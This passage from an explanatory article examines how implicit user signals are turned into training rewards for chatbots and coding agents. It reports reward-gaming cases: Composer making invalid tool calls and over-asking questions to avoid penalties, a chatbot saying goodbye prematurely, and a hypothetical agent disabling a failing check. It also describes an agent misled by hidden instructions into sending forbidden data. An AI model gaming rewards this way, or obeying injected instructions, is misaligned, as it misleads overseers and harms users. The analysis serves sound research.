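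Liu and colleagues then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method, KTO, raises the probability of answers that users praised, lowers the probability of answers they criticised, and ignores turns without feedback. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test conversations, Vicuna's score hardly changed (6.09 before training and 6.09 or 6.15 after, depending on the chat log used for training). On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, its score dropped from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3. Mistral started with much lower scores and improved, mainly with the WildChat data.

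The content of a complaint was more useful than the bare fact of it, but only on short questions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, either with the user's criticism in view or from the original request alone, and trained the models to imitate the rewrites. Vicuna's scores with the WildChat data were:

| Training examples | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised answers, rewritten with the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 |
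| Criticised answers, rewritten without it | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Randomly chosen answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 28.7 |

On WildBench, rewriting random answers worked at least as well as rewriting the ones users had complained about. Most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

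The scoring may also have contributed, since GPT-4 graded both tests. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge model preferred rewrites made without the user's feedback to those made with it. A judge with no information about what the user wanted can mark an answer down for providing it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do without labels. Their method has the model process a logged answer twice, once as it stood and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each word (strictly, each token, a word or part of one), the method calculates

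A = log [ P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. If a user asked for a yes or no, got a full sentence, and repeated the instruction, the extra words get a negative A.

This method leaves silence almost entirely unlabelled. An answer with no next message gives it nothing to compare, so Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback. When the next message is about something else, the values it assigns are close to zero and occasionally slightly positive. Training on the remaining 14,000 conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval win rate from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent and its score on hard mathematics and coding requests from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations gave 50.7 and 13.4, so the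 benefit depended partly on selecting users who reacted.

The final answer in a conversation never contributes to this training, although it is often the one that solved the problem or made the user give up.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tracked the effects of the labelling rule over many rounds of training. A small model attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and trained each night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted. Its average reward on 50 separate shopping tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, started at about 13. With a judge that had access to the true outcome, the average reached about 63 within two weeks.

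In one condition, the judge accepted an attempt only if the simulated user praised it. If the user stayed silent or moved on, the judge treated that as no information. It never accepted a failure, but it accepted at most seven attempts per run in 14 days. Three of the five runs finished at 54 to 61, while the other two finished at 14 to 19, hardly above where they started.

The next users were more realistic, and some politely thanked the model for a failed attempt before leaving. A separate model now classified their reactions. It ignored silence but mistook many of these polite thanks for praise. Three of the five runs collapsed to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night of training, and one to three such mistakes were enough to cause this. A revised version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, which reduced the share of give-ups and polite complaints classified as success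 from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. With this version, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks.

By day 60, however, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their training examples had stayed clean. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of examples, because leaving silence unlabelled kept failures out of the training data but also left less of it. The models were very small, the users were simulated, and Kongsilp had written the revised version's instructions after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent.

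Ignoring silence also does not prevent failed attempts from being accepted when users can't see the result. In a second test, a simulated customer asked an agent to change bookings or orders but could not check the database. The judge interpreted the customer's reactions correctly, but in 80 per cent of the accepted attempts, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

### When no reaction counts against an answer

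Some systems look for signs of pleasure instead of objections, and label everything else as bad. Pang and colleagues did this with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a social chatbot, collected between August 2022 and January 2023. One of their signals labelled a message good if the user replied, even angrily, and bad if the user left, even contentedly. Other signals required a long reply or a joyful one. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the label. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate messages and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

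| Signal for a good message | People preferred new / original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | 32.0% / 33.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply has at least 20 words | 43.0% / 31.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | 36.5% / 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

People judged the remaining pairs equal, and a language model rated the messages as controversial or unfriendly. Selecting for any reply made the chatbot more provocative without making people like it more. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoked users are more likely to write back. Selecting for joyful replies had the opposite effect, although the researchers warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

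Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried a much rarer signal in a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes their use of the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users of the Meta AI chatbot attached to about 0.1 per cent of messages. They labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, so the zeros included almost every good answer the chatbot had given. They trained a reward model on a million examples, after raising the share of loved messages to 10 per cent to give it enough positive examples to learn from.

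The reward model was good at predicting users' behaviour. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. Han and colleagues then used it as one of three rewards in training, next to helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and compared three weights in a live test with at least a million prompts each:

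| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. Han and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

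Users give a message a heart only if they like it and are in the mood to react. A goodbye makes them more likely to be in that mood without necessarily improving the answer. Because every message without a heart is labelled 0, the training data cannot show whether the user didn't like the message or just wasn't in the mood to react.

### Weighting by the objection rate

The same confusion affects complaints. Suppose an assistant handles two types of task, and gives 1,000 answers to each:

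| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted answers | 100 | 200 |
| Objection rate q | 50% | 10% |
| Complaints | 50 | 20 |
| Complaints ÷ q | 100 | 200 |
| Complaints ÷ q, if the developer takes B's q to be 20% | 100 | 100 |

The assistant looks better at B when judged by raw complaints, although it fails twice as often there. Dividing the number of complaints by q, the share of unwanted answers that users object to, corrects this. But if the developer believes that B's users object to 20 per cent of unwanted answers when they really object to 10, the estimated number of unwanted answers for B halves to 100, and the assistant looks equally good at both types.

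To rank A and B correctly, the developer therefore needs to know that B's q is below 20 per cent. If q is between 7 and 15 per cent, as in the earlier example of planted checks, B's estimate lies between about 130 and 290, which is still worse than A. With only 20 complaints, chance alone would give B a 95 per cent interval of about 120 to 310 unwanted answers, even if the developer knew q exactly.

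Mistaken complaints matter more where q is low. If B's users also object to 1 per cent of the 800 answers they wanted, the log shows 28 complaints, and dividing by 10 per cent gives 280. With f for the rate of mistaken objections and c for the share of all answers that draw a complaint, the correct formula is

share unwanted = (c − f) / (q − f)

which gives (2.8% − 1%) / (10% − 1%) = 20 per cent, or 200 answers.

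These totals can then be used to correct the training labels. If we again ignore mistaken complaints, 50 of A's 950 silent answers are unwanted, so each silent answer gets a label of 0.95 instead of 1. For B, 180 of 980 are unwanted, so each gets 0.82. This reduces the credit for silence on B, but it gives every silent answer of one type the same label and cannot show which were unwanted.

A second method applies the correction to the complaints. Each complaint about B counts as ten bad examples and minus nine good ones, where the subtraction offsets the unwanted answers that were counted as good because nobody complained. The 20 complaints then give 200 bad examples and leave 980 − 180 = 800 good ones, which matches the true totals. The model learns to avoid answers that resemble the criticised ones, including those that nobody reported. This works only if reported and unreported faults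 are alike. If users report formatting errors and overlook false statements, multiplying by ten makes the model very careful about formatting but doesn't teach it to avoid false statements.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use weights that vary from answer to answer. They work with copying, which they treat as a sign that the user liked the answer. Let p be the probability that the user likes an answer, and t the probability that a user who likes it copies it. An answer that nobody copied may still have been a success:

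P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose p, the share of answers that users like, is 80 per cent. For a factual question, where users might copy 90 per cent of the answers they like, there is a 29 per cent chance that they liked an answer they didn't copy. In casual conversation, where they might copy only 10 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent. This calculation uses the earlier formula for silence with no mistaken objections, replacing "unwanted" with "liked" and "objected to" with "copied".

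Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one small network to estimate p and another to estimate t, and uses the formula to divide each uncopied answer between "liked" and "disliked". Wang and colleagues tested it on three public datasets with known ratings, simulating which of the liked answers users would act on. Labelling every uncopied answer as bad gave R² values of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55, where 1 means perfect predictions, and ImplicitRM gave 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. On one dataset, ImplicitRM's advantage fell from about 0.65 when users acted on 10 per cent of the answers they liked to 0.10 when they acted on 90 per cent.

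The simulation does not show how well this works on a real log. The probability of a copy is p × t, so a developer can estimate only the product from the log, and swapping the estimates of p and t would fit the data equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated shares of liked and disliked answers are correct, but copying data alone is not enough to confirm those estimates. A developer still needs some planted checks or audited answers to distinguish tasks with unhappy users from those with quiet users.

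Reweighting by topic solves a related but easier problem. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that explicit feedback often covers less than a few per cent of interactions and that dissatisfied users are over-represented in it. To correct for this, the paper calculates the share of positive feedback within each topic, then weights the topics by their share of all traffic instead of their share of feedback. The basic method assumes that, within a topic, users are as likely to give feedback on a good answer as on a bad one. A log containing only complaints violates that assumption, although a second version of the method relaxes it.

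### Telling a used answer from an abandoned one

All these methods start from what the user did with the answer, which an empty edit field does not show. A user who sends a drafted email unchanged and a user who closes the window in disgust both leave the draft unedited. If the abandoned draft enters the data as an empty edit, it gets a penalty of zero and counts as perfect.

Developers disagree about what it means when a user leaves. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing agent failures, lists both an abruptly ended session and a thumbs-down as high-confidence signs of dissatisfaction, and treats a sudden change of topic as a hint that the user gave up. The problem is older in search engines, where people often leave a results page without clicking because they have already read what they needed. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), human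 judges reviewed searches on a site with AI-generated answers and found 1,008 abandoned searches that had succeeded and 325 searches that had failed even though the user clicked on a result. On a measure where always guessing the same outcome scores 0.50, the site's earlier rule for abandoned searches scored 0.45 and a model trained on several behavioural signals scored 0.68, so many departures remained hard to interpret even with better data.

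Sometimes the right label is "unknown". *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked a chatbot for advice on buying something. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing relevant afterwards, and nobody in the other 18 said whether they had bought anything. According to the paper, the outcomes were unobserved, so the purchase rate should not be read as zero.

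Several log fields help to separate use from abandonment:

| Field | Points to use | Points to abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, export or insert | The user copies the answer into a document | – |
| Send, save or push | The user sends the draft, or pushes the code to a shared repository | The draft stays unsent |
| Time on screen and scrolling | The user stays long enough to read to the end | The user leaves before the answer has finished |
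| Next request | It builds on the answer | It repeats the question, perhaps in a new conversation |
| Later state of the document | The text is still there | The user has written something else in its place |

One cell is empty because many answers only need to be read, so the lack of a copy is weak evidence. Reading leaves weaker traces than copying, but they can be informative. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a model that predicted which of two answers a person preferred relied more on mouse and gaze data, such as the time spent reviewing each answer, than on the length of the answers. Few products can track a user's eyes, but many can record how long an answer was visible. For coding agents, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) used code pushes as a sign of progress and found fewer pushes and earlier disengagement when the agent ran on GPT-5.

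The "next request" field depends on where a session ends. The search study closes a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, which it describes as standard in the industry. A user who tries an answer, finds that it fails and asks again an hour later would appear in the log as one silent session followed by a seemingly unrelated one. Linking requests by user and subject over several days would recover some of these objections, but would require storing more personal data.

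With these fields, a developer can sort unedited answers into used, abandoned and unknown, and decide how to label each group. Unknown answers are best left unlabelled. Abandoned answers should be labelled good or bad only after the developer has sampled them with follow-up questions or audits. Used answers are the best candidates for partial credit, but using an answer doesn't amount to approving it. The student who copied a wrong date into an essay used the answer without editing it or complaining, so the credit should depend on q for that kind of task.

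## Learning from accepted code suggestions and surviving edits

When a programmer pauses in a code editor, a completion tool may suggest code in grey text, which they can insert by pressing Tab. If they ignore it and keep typing, the text disappears and the tool records a rejection. When an agent edits a file, the new code is already in place, so if the programmer ignores it, the code stays and the log shows an edit that the user kept. Ignoring the code therefore counts as a rejection with the completion tool and as an acceptance with the agent.

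*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the reinforcement learning framework RLinf, gives an openly published version of the completion rule. It describes an open-source coding assistant modified to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a refusal when the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. A programmer who needs eleven seconds to read a long suggestion, or who has stepped away from the computer, therefore counts as refusing it.

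When users overlook some of a tool's output, acceptance rates make code completions seem worse than they are, and survival rates make an agent's edits seem better than they are. Suppose users look at only half of the output. If they would accept 40 per cent of the completions they look at, the log shows 20 per cent accepted. If 20 per cent of an agent's edits are unwanted and users undo every unwanted edit they look at, 90 per cent of the edits stay, although only 80 per cent were wanted.

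*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that 535 programmers at Microsoft accepted about a fifth of 168,807 suggestions from GitHub Copilot and refused the rest. Many of the refusals may reflect what the programmer was doing at the time. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers labelled their activity at each of 1,096 suggestions, for instance as thinking or looking at documentation. A model that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 62 per cent of the time, and adding these labels raised that to 84 per cent. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the programmers added the labels afterwards, when they already knew which suggestions they had accepted.

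### Rewarding the Tab key

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its completion model, Tab, on acceptances and refusals. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method. The model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which amounts to more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model should show nothing when the user is unlikely to accept. GitHub Copilot reportedly handled this in 2022 with a separate filter that hid suggestions scoring below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained the completion model itself, and Jain illustrates the reward with these numbers:

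| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user does not accept it | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25 per cent, so below that threshold the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to show further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

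The training algorithm is a *policy gradient*, which estimates how to change the weights so that the average reward rises:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and J(θ) for the average reward they produce. The situation s is the current state of the user's code, and a is the model's action, which may be to show nothing. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the resulting reward. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to shift the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many situations and actions. For each suggestion, the algorithm finds the shift that would make it more probable and multiplies that shift by the reward, so a user's refusal moves the weights the opposite way.

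The formula holds only for suggestions produced by the current weights, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jain described it.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher accept rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. In that case, the accept rate rose almost entirely because the model withheld suggestions that users would have ignored. Fewer unwanted suggestions help users concentrate, but these figures don't show that the accepted code got better.

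The reward depends on whether users accept a suggestion, not on whether the code is correct, so a fault lowers the reward only when users spot it before they press Tab. For example, one of two suggestions for comparing dates might fail on the last day of the month. If users accept each of them 40 per cent of the time, each earns 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on average. If the faulty one is shorter and users accept it 45 per cent of the time, it earns 0.20, and training favours it.

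Rewarding acceptance can also favour fragments. If each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 90 per cent chance of being what the user wants, the first line alone is right 90 per cent of the time and the whole suggestion only 59 per cent. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with correct solutions to 164 programming problems. They cut each solution off at every possible point and used a model trained on Copilot acceptances to predict which version a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the version predicted most likely to be accepted ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. The researchers note that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which would also bias the model towards short ones. Cursor's adjustment for size may reduce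 this problem.

RLinf rebuilt Cursor's training loop but didn't have enough real users, so it used a language model to score completions out of ten. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly higher than the average for a model in the same family about twenty times its size. This shows that the loop can raise a score, but not whether a suggestion should be labeled bad when the user has pressed no key for ten seconds.

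### Training an agent on live use

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks by reading files, running commands and making edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
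2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Developers use live data because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately but not the programmer's behavior. Models can imitate users, but they introduce errors of their own.

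In an A/B test, Cursor gave old and new versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. Edits by the new version were 2.28 per cent more likely to persist in the codebase, and its users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It also responded 10.3 per cent faster. These are Cursor's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the original rates or how long an edit had to persist.

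Both measures based on users' reactions improve whenever users object less, whatever the reason. For instance, if faults became slightly harder to notice and the objection rate fell from 50 to 48.4 per cent, complaints would drop by about as much as Cursor reported without any result being better. The faster responses may also have made some users more tolerant. To rule out these explanations, Cursor would need to estimate the objection rate for each version, for example from planted checks.

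Jackson and colleagues describe two faults in the reward. One involved tool calls, the structured requests through which Composer reads files or runs commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Broken tool calls could become more probable without being rewarded. Each penalty makes a particular kind of failed attempt less probable. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to one, so actions that aren't penalized become more probable. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken tool calls in the data as negative examples.

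The case for leaving uncertain results unlabelled is less clear when the model's own behaviour produces the next log, because discarding those results can teach the model to fail in ways that get discarded. For example, if a developer drops every session that a user abandons, training never penalises answers so bad that users leave.

The other fault affected editing. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a risky edit could bring a penalty, while a clarifying question could not. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage it from asking too many questions. Without a change to the reward, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

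Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but a suggestion with a better than 25 per cent chance of acceptance earns more than zero on average, so the model should act above that threshold. Composer's reward had no working threshold of this kind, and the agent did less. The effect of silence on an agent thus depends on which actions the reward can penalise, and a reward that misses unrequested edits could instead lead the agent to act more freely.

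### What real users can and cannot expose

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk in live training but is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work and will object if the model doesn't help, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. As Jackson and colleagues state, this argument depends on the reward capturing what users want.

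Reading absent complaints as approval works best for faults that users can see. Someone who asked for an edit and received a third clarifying question knows that the work isn't done. Even so, Cursor credits its own monitoring with catching this problem and does not mention complaints.

For hidden faults, live training can make matters worse. Suppose an agent can make a failing test pass either by repairing the code or by switching off the check, as in the time-zone example. A session earns +1 if the user doesn't object and −1 if they do:

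| Method | Unwanted results | Objection rate | Sessions with an objection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 20% | 90% | 18% | 0.64 |
| Switch off the check | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.90 |

Training would favour switching off the check because users rarely find out, even though they never want it switched off. A simulation could penalise this every time by comparing the settings before and after the task, but only if its designers had anticipated it. Simulations can therefore catch known problems that users wouldn't see, while live users can report visible problems that no designer anticipated.

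Most interactions are short enough that Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so this feedback also misses bugs that surface a month later. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. But a user who comes back after several hours also has more to check, and the Anthropic figures cited earlier suggest that people question work less often when it looks finished.

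### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers sometimes press Tab to accept a suggestion before they have judged the code. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), some Copilot users accepted a suggestion and put off thinking about it until later. In this state, they accepted 98 per cent of suggestions, compared with 12 per cent when they were thinking about new code to write. The 98 per cent is true almost by definition, since the label for this state describes people who accept before checking.

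Programmers later edited 53 per cent of the suggestions they had accepted without checking, but only 18 per cent of those they had checked first. The two groups of suggestions were about the same length, so a developer couldn't separate them by size. A reward based only on the Tab key gives both groups full credit. The study is small and concerns a 2022 tool that offered a few lines at a time, whereas a programmer now may put off checking an entire feature.

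### How much agent code survives

Measuring whether code persists takes later corrections into account. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to public logging. Only 59.4 per cent of the agents' code ended up in a *commit*, a saved set of changes to a project. Users chose to leave out most of the rest. This is substantial evidence that these early adopters, at least, judge what agents write.

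Baumann and colleagues also ran a scanner for known kinds of security weakness, and grouped the sessions by the share of committed code the agent had written. In "vibe coding" sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of it.

| Type of session | Agent's code that reached a commit | Weaknesses introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrote all committed code | – | 0.12 |
| Person and agent both wrote code | 55.9% | 0.15 |
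| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 0.47 |

A reward for surviving edits would favour the vibe-coding sessions, although their code contained about three times as many weaknesses per line as the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues note that more of the agent's code may have survived in these sessions because it was better targeted or because users checked it less carefully. The sessions may also have involved different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't show that survival causes or conceals weaknesses.

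In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after about half of all prompts, and they pushed back about as often when vibe coding as in other sessions. These rates don't show whether users noticed the security weaknesses, because the weaknesses are so rare that noticing every one would hardly change how often users complained.

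Other researchers have followed code after a team merges it into the project's shared version. Agents usually propose their changes in a *pull request*, which other people can review before someone merges it. These studies report a *hazard ratio*, which compares how quickly people or agents later change agent-written and human-written lines. A ratio below 1 means that the agent-written lines last longer.

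Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. Agent code lasted longer than human code when every pull request had equal weight (hazard ratio 0.83), but there was no significant difference when every line had equal weight. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, also found no significant difference in survival across 182 projects (hazard ratio 1.11, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agent-written lines had corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49 per cent higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of agent lines and 2.7 per cent of human lines. Two groups of code can therefore survive equally well and still differ in how often they are wrong.

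The bug-fix result is less certain than it looks. Xia and Miller used rules and a language model to classify the purpose of each change. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the analysis on their own data and found that the result depended on the classifier. They also ran 88 versions of their survival analysis. When they treated each line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that people changed code from Devin, a largely autonomous agent, sooner than human code. Only 3 comparisons suggested this after they allowed for similarities between lines in the same project, which is no more than chance would produce.

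A developer who rewards persistence has to make the same choices as these researchers. *Will It Survive?* shows how much those choices matter with a hypothetical example. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, while 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody ever changes. The modified share is 91 per cent of lines but only 1 per cent of pull requests. If the reward counts lines, running an automatic formatter could produce a very large penalty for good code.

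Survival also depends on which file the code is in. In the same study, a file's size and recent history better predicted whether someone would modify the agent's code than the text of the code did, scoring 0.78 against 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50. A reward for persistence would therefore partly reward an agent for working in files that people rarely open. Modifications are also not always corrections. Of the commits that changed agent code, about 38 per cent made improvements or added features and about 36 per cent fixed bugs.

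These findings suggest a more cautious way to label edits. Lines changed to fix a bug can count as bad, while lines changed for formatting or a new feature stay unlabelled. Surviving lines earn partial credit only if there is evidence that someone had a chance to find a fault, such as by working in the file or running the code. None of these studies tested a reward based on these labels, and it would still miss faults that don't show up in normal use.

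### What a merged pull request shows

A merge shows that someone let the code in, which might make it stronger evidence of approval than survival, but it doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29 per cent of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35 per cent of those written by people. The high overall figure therefore probably reflects which projects use agents more than how those projects treat agents' work.

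Many of the reviews also came from other agents. In projects where both people and agents wrote pull requests, Duma and colleagues' counts imply that at least one person took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the human ones. But 26 per cent of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, against 2 per cent on human ones. The remaining comments include detailed criticism and brief messages such as "thanks". A training process that treats every reviewed pull request as evidence of human approval would count all of these reviews and comments as approval.

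Other evidence points to closer scrutiny of AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones, but that the share without any review has been falling. In projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests had no review, against 25 per cent of their bug fixes. Teams may sensibly be saving their attention for riskier changes, but this means the objection rate differs between types of change.

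Xia and Miller found that agent code needed more maintenance relative to human code in projects that merged more changes without review. Each 10-point increase in the share of unreviewed pull requests was associated with a roughly 6 per cent increase in this relative maintenance burden. The association was barely statistically significant, and projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways.

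Even when a user explicitly approves work, the log can omit the conditions they set. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, describes an engineer who approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone first fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform had no way to store the condition and recorded two ordinary approvals. Both changes were merged without the fix, which the engineer later submitted separately for one of them. In a training set, both would look like work the engineer had accepted as it stood.

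### Which products train on this record

GitHub now trains on this kind of data by default for individual users of Copilot. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) sets a start date of 24 April 2026 for the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. Users can opt out, and the change does not affect the Business and Enterprise plans. The data listed in GitHub's policy include "outputs accepted or modified by you", along with the surrounding code and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

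In the policy, GitHub doesn't explain how it turns an accepted output into a training label. As evidence that such data help, it cites higher acceptance rates in several programming languages after training on Microsoft employees' interactions. Those figures have the same limitation as Tab's, because users can accept code more often without the code being correct more often.

Cursor confirms in its posts that it trains Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions and Composer on users' responses, but it doesn't specify there which accounts supply the data or what the default setting is. Customers of either company would need to check the terms for their own plan to find out whether their accepted code is used in training. GitHub still excludes individual users who opted out of data collection before the change, but it includes those who have never opened the privacy settings, so an unchanged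 setting is poor evidence that a user knows about the training or agrees to it.

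## Reading approvals given at permission prompts

A click on "allow" looks like better evidence of approval than an unedited answer or a surviving line of code, because it concerns one specific command that has not run yet. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent is working. In March 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). One session can therefore add dozens of approvals to a log, and a developer who learns from that log has to decide how much each one reveals about what the user wanted.

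### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

In the invented session described earlier, the developer took one second to allow a command that deletes the project's installed packages and downloads them again. To judge that request, the developer would need to know several things:

| What the developer needs to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Which files the command deletes | Partly in the command |
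| Whether a colleague has altered the installed packages by hand | In the package folder |
| Whether the download will bring back the same versions | In the project's list of versions |
| Whether the failing test calls for a reinstall | In the agent's earlier steps |
| Whether anyone can undo the command | In the backups, if there are any |

The prompt contains only part of the answer to the first question. A developer who already knows the rest can approve the command in a second, but so can one who hasn't read it, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

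*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that permission prompts show commands but not their effects on files. It reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a user had asked to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, changed the word, and then searched the file for the old and new words. Only someone fluent in shell syntax could tell that this edit was harmless. A short command can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

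Even a user who understands the command may lack the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, misled by instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the recipient is correct, and the file name is unremarkable. The prompt doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows, which the user had told the agent not to send.

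### How a click differs from silence

A permission prompt removes some of the obstacles to recording a user's objection to a fault. It shows the request on the screen and lets the user refuse before the agent acts, and the system records the refusal. The objection rate q then depends mainly on whether users read the request, recognise what is wrong with it, and think refusing is worth the trouble.

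A command waiting at a permission prompt doesn't run until someone answers, whereas an agent's edit stays even if nobody looks at it. A click therefore shows that a person was present, which silence does not. However, clicking "allow" is usually the quickest way to get the agent moving again, so a user in a hurry has a reason to click it whatever the request contains.

The click authorises the displayed command, whether or not the user approves of it. In the invoice example, the click authorises sending the file, but the user has not knowingly lifted the restriction on raw data. An accurate log would record that the user allowed this command at this time and mark the user's opinion of it as unknown.

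### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic planted a bad request to measure how often people refuse one. It reports the experiment in its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it considers irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

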